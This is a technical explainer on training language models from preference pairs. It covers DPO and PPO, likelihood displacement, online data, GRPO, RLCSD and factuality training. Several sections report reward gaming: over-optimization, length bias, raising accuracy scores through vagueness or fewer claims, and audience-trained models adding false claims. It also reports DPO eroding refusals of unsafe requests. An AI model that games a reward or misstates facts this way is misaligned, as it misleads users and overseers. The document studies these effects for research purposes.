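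The interval around the win rate accounts only for chance in which prompts and answers the test included. A second training run with a different random seed may give a different policy, which is why Pan and colleagues averaged three runs. If the judge prefers long answers, adding more comparisons won't remove that bias, so the developer should report the average length of each policy's answers next to the win rate.

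## Turning the pairs into a trained model

The two main ways to train a policy from preference pairs are to train a reward model on them and run PPO against it, as Yang and colleagues did in RLCD, or to train the policy on them directly with DPO, as most of the later studies did. DPO is simpler and takes less compute. But it can make the chosen answers less likely along with the rejected ones, and it usually does worse than methods in which the policy generates new answers during training.

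### Two routes to the same goal

With PPO, developers use the pairs only to train the reward model. PPO itself then needs prompts but no pairs. Developers have to run the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, and usually a value model, which estimates the reward an unfinished answer will get. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow.

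DPO needs only the policy and the frozen copy, and the policy writes nothing during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward $r$, one policy achieves this goal best:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

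This policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.1 points more than another gains a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, relative to it. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, we can rewrite the goal for each prompt as

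$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But Rafailov and colleagues solved the first equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

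The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels out. Putting the rest into the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

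Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the expression in the large brackets is the margin. Training puts the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.05 once the margin reaches 3.

Training with DPO on a fixed dataset is more like teaching a classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones than like reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions and learns from their rewards, whereas DPO generates no new answers during training and scores none outside the dataset. DPO shares its objective with RLHF, but even in theory the two lead to the same policy only under ideal conditions, including preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as free of reinforcement learning, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison,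 Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it offline reinforcement learning.

### How a chosen answer can become less likely

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training.

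Now suppose both log-probabilities fell instead, by 1 for the chosen answer and by 6 for the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (-1-(-6))$, again 0.5, so the loss is the same. But the chosen answer now has 37% of its original probability. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be better or worse than the chosen one.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that it is also easier to reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely than by making the chosen answer more likely. If both answers have a probability of 2%, raising the chosen answer to 3% widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.41, while lowering the rejected answer to 1% widens it by 0.69.

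*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and shows that it can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token, before training and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
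|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96, 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85, 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants; a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65, 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; variants of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98, 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; variants of "Sure" |

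The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't show how harmful the fall is. When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the notable gains went to tokens with the same meaning, such as lowercase "yes". When the two tokens in a pair had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues explain this by the way a language model represents each token as a vector. Training on a pair favors tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In an invented example, the first number in a vector stands for negation and the second for emphasis. If the chosen answer "No" is (1, 0) and the rejected answer "Never" is (1.2, 1), the difference is (−0.2, −1). "Yes", at (−1, 0), has an inner product of +0.2 with this difference, while another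 spelling of "no", at (1, 0), has −0.2. The subtraction cancels most of the negation the two answers share, and the remainder happens to favor "Yes".

### When displacement does harm, and how to prevent it

The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other answers. When both answers were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the requests, a small reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not seen in training.

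Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. This makes it more plausible that pairs of refusals contributed to the safety losses that Wang, Chen and colleagues found with answers from stronger models, but doesn't prove that they did in that data.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score (CHES). As a model processes an answer, it computes a vector at each token. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of these vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

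$$H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. On a general preference dataset, training on groups of pairs with higher scores reduced the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on groups with low scores increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops in probability.

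These results don't necessarily contradict the advice to make the two answers alike in everything except the intended attribute, because two refusals don't differ in that attribute. Edit distance was a poor predictor of whether the chosen answers became less likely during training, so a small edit may not be a problem if the model clearly represents the difference it makes. Developers who edit answers should still check for this drop in likelihood.

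One remedy is to remove similar pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. This is a drastic filter, and in this case most of the discarded pairs were of little use for training the model to refuse.

Developers can also add a term to the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that such a term largely stops the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but that the model still gets worse at some tasks outside the training target. So displacement can't be the only cause of lost abilities.

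A third approach changes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes. The paper's method, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls, which reduced the figure to 4.21%. However, better training curves don't guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for the number of comparisons.

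Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved models on such tasks despite displacement. The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO tended to make models worse.

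### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues ran the best-known controlled comparison of the two routes. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model from 2023, and used five preference datasets. On each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, which used the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives the average score over six categories of ability and the score for truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA.

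| Pairs | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

The starting model averaged 56.8 and scored 56.6 for truthfulness. PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but by a mean of only 0.7 points. The choice of pairs mattered more, since DPO's average varied by more than 6 points across datasets.

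The average differences between the methods on single abilities came mostly from particular datasets. PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness on average, but most of this gap came from Nectar, and PPO scored higher with UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave the best policies. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Neither method changed the factual knowledge score by as much as one point with any of these datasets, so preference training evidently taught the model few new facts.

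A better reward model also improved the trained policy only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13B reward model with a 70B one. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers from the starting model, the larger one raised the average gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the average score of the policy trained with PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the improvement was in mathematics.

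These results come from 2024 and from models that are now old, and none of the datasets contained pairs made with opposed prompts. On pairs made that way, Liu, Bai and colleagues got much better results from DPO than from PPO. PPO's small lead is therefore not a good reason to choose it for every set of contrasted pairs.

### Fresh answers and fixed answers

PPO and DPO differ in their training algorithms and in where the answers come from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the answers' source by using DPO throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline version learned from existing pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions started from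 the same model and took the same number of training steps, but GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries.

This is puzzling because the reward model contains only information that was already in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two versions should produce equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum. They tested several explanations for the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely improved it, so the gain did not come simply from having more data. A round of online training also improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need a wide variety of answers.

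Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and online training then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. They present this explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is fair. It also suggests a risk for contrasted pairs, since the simplest rule that separates the answers may be about length.

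*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another limit of fixed data. In its analysis, an answer that never appears in the dataset provides no preference signal. In a real network, training on other answers can still make such an answer more likely, and with fixed pairs nothing corrects this if the answer is bad. With fresh data, a bad answer that becomes more likely will eventually be sampled and get a low score.

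The new answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers from older and newer versions. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model only. Semi-online DPO updated the answering model every few steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. They also tested GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair contained a right and a wrong one. For general instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst answers.

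| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers clearly helped on all three tests. In mathematics, the differences between the last three rows are within the margin of error, and updating only every 100 steps did just as well (58.9). On general instructions, training was unstable with updates this infrequent. Semi-online training can save a lot of time because many computers can generate answers in parallel while the policy trains.

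In the mathematics experiments with fresh data, the chosen answers did not become much less likely, and adding a supervised fine-tuning term did not help. This suggests that displacement is less of a problem when the pairs are regenerated as the policy changes, at least if each pair contains a right and a wrong answer.

Studies from 2026 support training on the policy's own answers but also show why fixed data remains popular. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM 9B gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on pairs written by another model, much less than it gained from its own answers. Other models' answers are not always this weak a source, since Geng and colleagues got large improvements from them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that many methods with "online" in their name collect answers in batches, so they are only partly online. Even fresh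 data is limited, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), because the policy can learn only from answers it can already write.

The main argument for fixed pairs is that they cost less than online training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO for this reason to train a system that carries out long research tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs in total.

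Developers need a reward model or a checker to label ordinary answers that the policy writes during training. Pairs from opposed prompts don't need either, because the prompt used for each answer determines its label. In principle, developers could instead give the opposed prompts to the updated policy from time to time and label the new pairs without a judge.

### When the reward rises and the quality does not

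Reward over-optimization happens when a policy's reward keeps rising but its answers stop improving or get worse. It happens because a reward model's score is partly quality and partly error. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in quality, and the other point is error. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. The problem can be worse if the policy learns to produce a type of answer that the reward model consistently overrates.

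The clearest sign that a model is over-optimizing its reward is that the reward rises during training while an independent measure, such as human ratings or a different judge, levels off or falls. Other changes, such as longer answers, can give an earlier warning. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with general instructions, answers grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep.

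Other abilities can also suffer. Online DPO on general instructions raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0. The reward and the chat benchmarks did not reveal this drop. Training on general and mathematical prompts together, with a checker for the mathematics, raised Math500 to 57.3 and Arena-Hard to 57.1.

A reliable checker gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit errors, but training can still go wrong. In some of the mathematics runs, answers suddenly became very short and the policy solved fewer of the problems it hadn't trained on. This happened when the researchers kept the reference model for the KL penalty fixed instead of updating it. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply in online mathematics training. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same answer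 every time, so further sampling gives it little new to learn from.

Offline DPO doesn't track the reward of newly sampled answers during training, which makes problems harder to notice. Developers can plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, since the loss depends only on the difference between them. They should also periodically sample answers from the policy and have someone read them.

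### Groups of right and wrong answers

Newer reinforcement learning methods build the contrast into each training step. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

$$A=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

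If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all wrong, there is no contrast and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

A group like this is close to a set of contrasted pairs, since the same policy wrote all the answers and a rule labels them. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right answer in a group with every wrong one and trained on all the pairs with DPO. The results were about the same as with one random pair, which did about as well as GRPO. In mathematics, the contrast between right and wrong answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

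GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even if the answer has thousands of tokens and only one step was wrong. One way to get more detailed feedback is to show the model a correct solution as a hint, then have it recompute the probability of each token in the answer it already wrote. A token that becomes more probable is presumably part of a good step. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation, because the same model acts as teacher and student.

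*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that the hint also changes the model's style. A model that can see the solution tends to write shorter, more assertive text with less hedging. The hint changed the log-probabilities of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by 0.263 on average, but those of numbers and mathematical symbols by only 0.083. Training on this signal mostly taught the policy to write as if it already had the answer.

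### RLCSD: comparing correct and wrong hints

RLCSD (Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive on-policy Self-Distillation) is a different method from RLCD, although both use opposed prompts. Pan, Tao and colleagues give the model a correct solution in one prompt and a wrong solution in the other, and subtract the effect of the wrong one. Both prompts have the same wording and present the solution as correct, so any change in style that comes simply from having a solution should largely cancel out.

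The signal for each token $y_t$ is

$$e_t=\log \pi(y_t\mid \text{correct hint})-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y_t\mid \text{wrong hint }k)\right)$$

where each probability also depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The wrong hints are $K = 4$ of the policy's own failed answers to the same prompt. Suppose that a number in an answer has a probability of 0.6 under the correct hint and 0.2 on average under the wrong ones. The signal is $\log 3$, or 1.10. If the word "Therefore" has a probability of 0.5 under both kinds of hint, its signal is zero.

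RLCSD uses this signal to adjust the advantage from GRPO. It limits the adjustment to between −0.5 and 0.5, and a signal of 1.10 becomes an adjustment of +0.34. In the group with two right answers out of eight, the number's advantage would rise from 1.73 to 2.07 in a right answer. In a wrong answer it would change from −0.58 to −0.23, so the policy gets a smaller penalty for a step that fits the correct solution. The adjustment can shrink an advantage to zero but never reverse its sign. Only about 20% to 30% of tokens have a strong enough signal to be adjusted.

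The table shows average scores on three mathematics competitions and on a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

| Model | Mathematics: untrained, GRPO, RLCSD | Logic: untrained, GRPO, RLCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.9, 55.1, 56.5 | 47.6, 53.1, 60.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5, 77.0, 78.4 | 60.1, 63.1, 68.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6, 78.6, 79.1 | 59.6, 66.0, 69.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.3, 79.0, 79.1 | 56.2, 61.2, 66.1 |

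Pan, Tao and colleagues emphasize gains of up to 12.9 points over the untrained model. Compared with GRPO, RLCSD gained 3.3 to 7.4 points in logic but only 0.1 to 1.4 in mathematics. Three of the four logic tests had 100 questions each, so each logic average has a standard error of about two points. The logic result is convincing mainly because RLCSD beat GRPO on all four models. The mathematics result is weaker, especially for the two larger models.

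The method needed the wrong hints. With only the correct hint, Qwen3 4B scored 74.8 in mathematics and 61.5 in logic, worse than GRPO without any hints. Using both hints but ignoring the checker's verdict on the whole answer gave 75.7 and 62.4, also worse than GRPO. The contrast therefore helps decide which steps should get more credit, but it can't replace the check on the final answer. Adding wrong hints to two earlier self-distillation methods brought smaller gains of 0.1 to 1.4 points.

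### Choosing a route

Offline DPO is a sensible first test for most developers with a new set of contrasted pairs, because it takes little compute and quickly shows whether the model learns anything from the pairs. If it does, and a reward model or checker is available, training on new answers sampled from the model and scored that way is likely to improve the result.

| Route | What developers need | Where it fits best | What to watch |
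|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Only the pairs | A first test; a small budget; tasks where each attempt is expensive | Chosen answers becoming less likely; pairs without a real difference |
| Reward model and PPO | Pairs, further prompts, and enough memory for several models | Qualities that no program can check, given a large budget | Reward rising without better ratings from an independent judge; longer answers |
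| Online or semi-online DPO | A reward model or checker to label new answers | Most of the benefit of fresh data with simpler training than PPO | The same signs as for PPO; unstable training if updates are too rare |
| GRPO with a checker | Several answers per prompt and a reliable check | Mathematics, programming and logic | Wrong answers that pass the check; falling entropy; prompts with no contrast |
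| RLCSD | The same as GRPO, plus a correct solution and extra computation for the hints | Long reasoning, where one verdict gives little information about single steps | Small gains over GRPO in mathematics; evidence from only one paper so far |

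## Training for factual accuracy

Training on general preferences can make a model state more false claims, because people and judge models favor detailed, confident answers and seldom check the facts. Developers can instead check the claims in each answer and mark the more accurate answer in each pair as preferred. This usually raises the share of claims that are true, but in several experiments part of the gain came from answers that made fewer claims. A model can also look more accurate by declining to answer.

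### Why a preferred answer need not be true

Checking an answer takes much longer than forming an impression of it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about nine minutes for a professional fact-checker to check one biography written by a model. At that rate, checking both answers in 40,000 pairs would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A rater with one minute per pair must judge by what is easy to see, such as detail and a confident tone.

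In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on pairs that the model itself had judged by how well each answer followed the instructions. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the starting model 73% of the time. But the average number of false claims in the trained model's biographies rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while the number of true claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, so about 70% of the added claims were false. Its answers to two other sets of factual questions also gained both true and false claims.

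*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same problem in newer models. The researchers trained seven open models with ordinary DPO and had GPT-4o mini score the answers for accuracy. The share of answers with noticeable errors rose for five of the seven. If the test had 500 prompts, as the rounding of the figures suggests, only two of these increases are hard to explain by chance: Qwen2 7B went from 18.2% to 23.8%, and Gemma 2 2B from 9.8% to 14.2%. The researchers attribute the problem to annotators who prefer confident errors. In their example, an annotator picks an elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital over the bare word "Canberra". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

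### Training on an audience's choices

A model trained on an audience's preferences may start to distort facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated audiences. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages on the same subject and chose one.

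In one version, El and Zou used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, and discarded the other. In the second, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had written about the two messages. Neither version used a pair loss such as DPO, so the study is evidence about what training on audience choices reinforces. DPO on the same choices might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

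GPT-4o looked for false claims in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the results for the version with written feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
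| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, of which about 49 contained false claims after training, compared with 17 before. In one, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the source article reported at least 78. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but doesn't show how rare such posts remained. The increases in sales amount to about four pitches in a thousand, too few to mean much, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The headline figures for sales and elections also combine gains from one training method or model with harms from another.

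False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### How developers make factual pairs

To train for accuracy, developers can keep the machinery of preference training and replace the judge's overall impression with a fact check. Tian and colleagues set out the basic procedure:

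1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checker estimates whether each claim is true.
4. The answer's score is the average over its claims.
5. For every two answers to a prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer. Ties drop out.
6. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO.

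With ten biographies per person, step 5 gives up to 45 pairs for each. Tian and colleagues had 296 people in their training set, so they could get up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

The first of the two checkers tried, FactScore, compares each claim in an answer with the relevant Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports. This works only where a reliable source exists and the checker finds the right passage.

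The second checker uses no source and relies on the model's own consistency. It turns the claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", which the model answers 20 times. If 16 of the answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.8. The method assumes that a model's answers tend to agree when it has learned a fact and to vary when it fabricates one. But a misconception that the model repeats every time would score 1. The score is also the share of answers in the largest matching group, whatever the original claim was, so a claim that Ma plays the flute would score 0.8 in this example too.

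### The share of true claims and their number

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. The long one makes ten claims, eight of them true, and the short one makes three, all true. The procedure above picks the short one because 100% of its claims are true, compared with 80% for the long one. A developer who counted true claims instead would pick the long one.

Which answer is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose each true claim adds one point and each false claim subtracts $c$ points. The long answer, with eight true claims and two false ones, scores $8-2c$, and the short one, with three true claims, scores 3. The long answer is better when $c$ is below 2.5. Two wrong details may be acceptable in exchange for five more correct ones to someone curious about an actor, but not to someone looking up the dose of a medicine.

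DPO on this pair makes the whole long answer less likely, including its eight true claims. Scoring by the share of true claims does not itself penalize length, since 90 true claims out of 100 score the same as 9 out of 10. But a model is usually more accurate on the main facts about a person than on the details, so each further claim is more likely to be false than the last. A policy trained on many such pairs can therefore raise its score by ending its answers earlier.

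A model can also raise its score by being vague. Mary Wollstonecraft was born on 27 April 1759, but a model unsure of the date can write that she was born in the eighteenth century. This counts as one true claim, just as the exact date would, so neither the share nor the number of true claims reflects that the reader has learned less.

A useful measure for interpreting the experiments is the number of true claims lost for each false claim removed. Replacing the long biography with the short one removes two false claims and loses five true ones, or 2.5 true claims for each false one.

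### Fewer false claims, or fewer claims

Three groups counted true and false claims in model-written biographies before and after training. Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on factual pairs alone. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on factual pairs, ordinary preference pairs, or both. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a variant of DPO that learns from single sentences. The table gives averages per biography. For the first two groups, "before" means after supervised fine-tuning. The groups used different biography subjects and different versions of the claim checker, so comparisons between them are rough.

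| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia check | 12.2 to 17.1 | 5.2 to 2.0 | 70.1% to 89.5% |
| Tian and colleagues, model's own consistency | 12.2 to 11.3 | 5.2 to 2.1 | 70.1% to 84.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, ordinary pairs | 21.1 to 24.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 | 44.7% to 42.3% |
| Lin and colleagues, factual pairs alone | 21.1 to 19.8 | 26.8 to 23.9 | 44.7% to 47.1% |
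| Lin and colleagues, full method | 21.1 to 25.9 | 26.8 to 28.5 | 44.7% to 47.9% |
| Gu and colleagues | 16.8 to 12.2 | 31.6 to 15.2 | 30.3% to 39.4% |

The Wikipedia check gave the best result, with more true claims and fewer false ones. The same was true for medical questions, where true claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and false ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. Human evaluators confirmed the gain on an older model, Llama 1 7B, rating 58% of the facts in its biographies as correct before factual training and 85% after.

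Training with the consistency check also removed most of the false claims from Llama 2's biographies, along with 0.28 true claims for each false one. The effect was less reliable on medical questions, where Llama 1 7B made more true claims after this training but also slightly more false ones.

Biographies from Gu and colleagues' model shrank from about 48 claims to 27, losing 0.29 true claims for each false one removed. That is a much smaller loss than the 2.5 in the worked example, and most readers would accept it. But the share of claims that were true rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, and readers can't tell from that rise alone that the biographies also lost more than a quarter of their correct information.

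The result also depends on the baseline. Tian and colleagues report that their factually trained Llama 2 model had a 58% lower error rate than Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta trained with RLHF. Their model's biographies contained more true claims than those of the supervised fine-tuned model, but two fewer than the chat model's 19.0.

### Accuracy and other skills

The gains held for people and medical conditions that did not appear in training, but Tian and colleagues tested only the types of task used in training. Training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated the Llama 1 model less conversational after training in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life.

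Lin and colleagues tested whether models still followed general instructions. The starting model won 27% of its comparisons against the model trained on ordinary pairs, and the model trained only on factual pairs won 41%. So factual pairs improved general quality somewhat, but much less than ordinary pairs did.

The full method is meant to improve both instruction following and factual accuracy. A model first classifies each prompt by whether it needs a factual answer. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. For factual prompts, supervised fine-tuning uses answers from the pretrained model, because answers by human writers may contain facts the model never learned. DPO then combines ordinary pairs with factual pairs, which contrast answers by accuracy. A factual pair is discarded if its two answers differ too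 much in how well they follow the instructions, which keeps the factual pairs from undoing the general training.

The resulting model won 51% of comparisons with the model trained in the ordinary way, so the two were about equal. It also made more true claims and fewer false ones than that model on all three sets of factual questions. On questions from AlpacaEval that need facts, true claims rose from 22.9 to 24.1 and false ones fell from 34.6 to 25.5. However, its biographies still contained slightly more false claims than the starting model's, because the ordinary pairs had made it write more.

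Some of the improvement came from shorter answers on subjects the model had learned little about. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known person, the ordinarily trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factually trained one wrote a short answer. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct answers about Ji Sung, who appears more often in the training data. Shortening answers only on subjects the model has learned little about removes few true claims.

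When Lin and colleagues applied factual pairs to every prompt, rather than only to factual prompts, the share of true claims in biographies rose a little further, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate against ordinary training fell from 52% to 47%. Training on factual pairs apparently makes responses somewhat worse on prompts where accuracy isn't the main concern.

### Pairs that teach a model to make things up

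One way to get accurate chosen answers is to let the model consult documents while writing them, and to take the rejected answers from the same model without documents. The way the answers were produced determines which one is labelled better, and this label is usually right. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B, whose biographies averaged 14.4 true and 22.0 false claims without documents, and 18.6 true and 15.9 false claims with them.

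After DPO on pairs whose chosen answers were written with documents, the model averaged 12.7 true and 34.9 false claims when answering without documents. Its share of true claims fell from 39.1% to 23.5%. Training instead on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by a fact check, raised the share to 41.6%, even though the chosen answers must have been less accurate than those written with documents.

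Gu and colleagues found the same with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had a reference document for the chosen answers only, training on the resulting pairs lowered its share of correct sentences on their main test from 49.2% to 39.4%. Training on pairs in which both answers came from the same prompt raised the share to 77.5%. The document pairs also made the model write far more, and the number of false sentences rose from 476 to 1,347.

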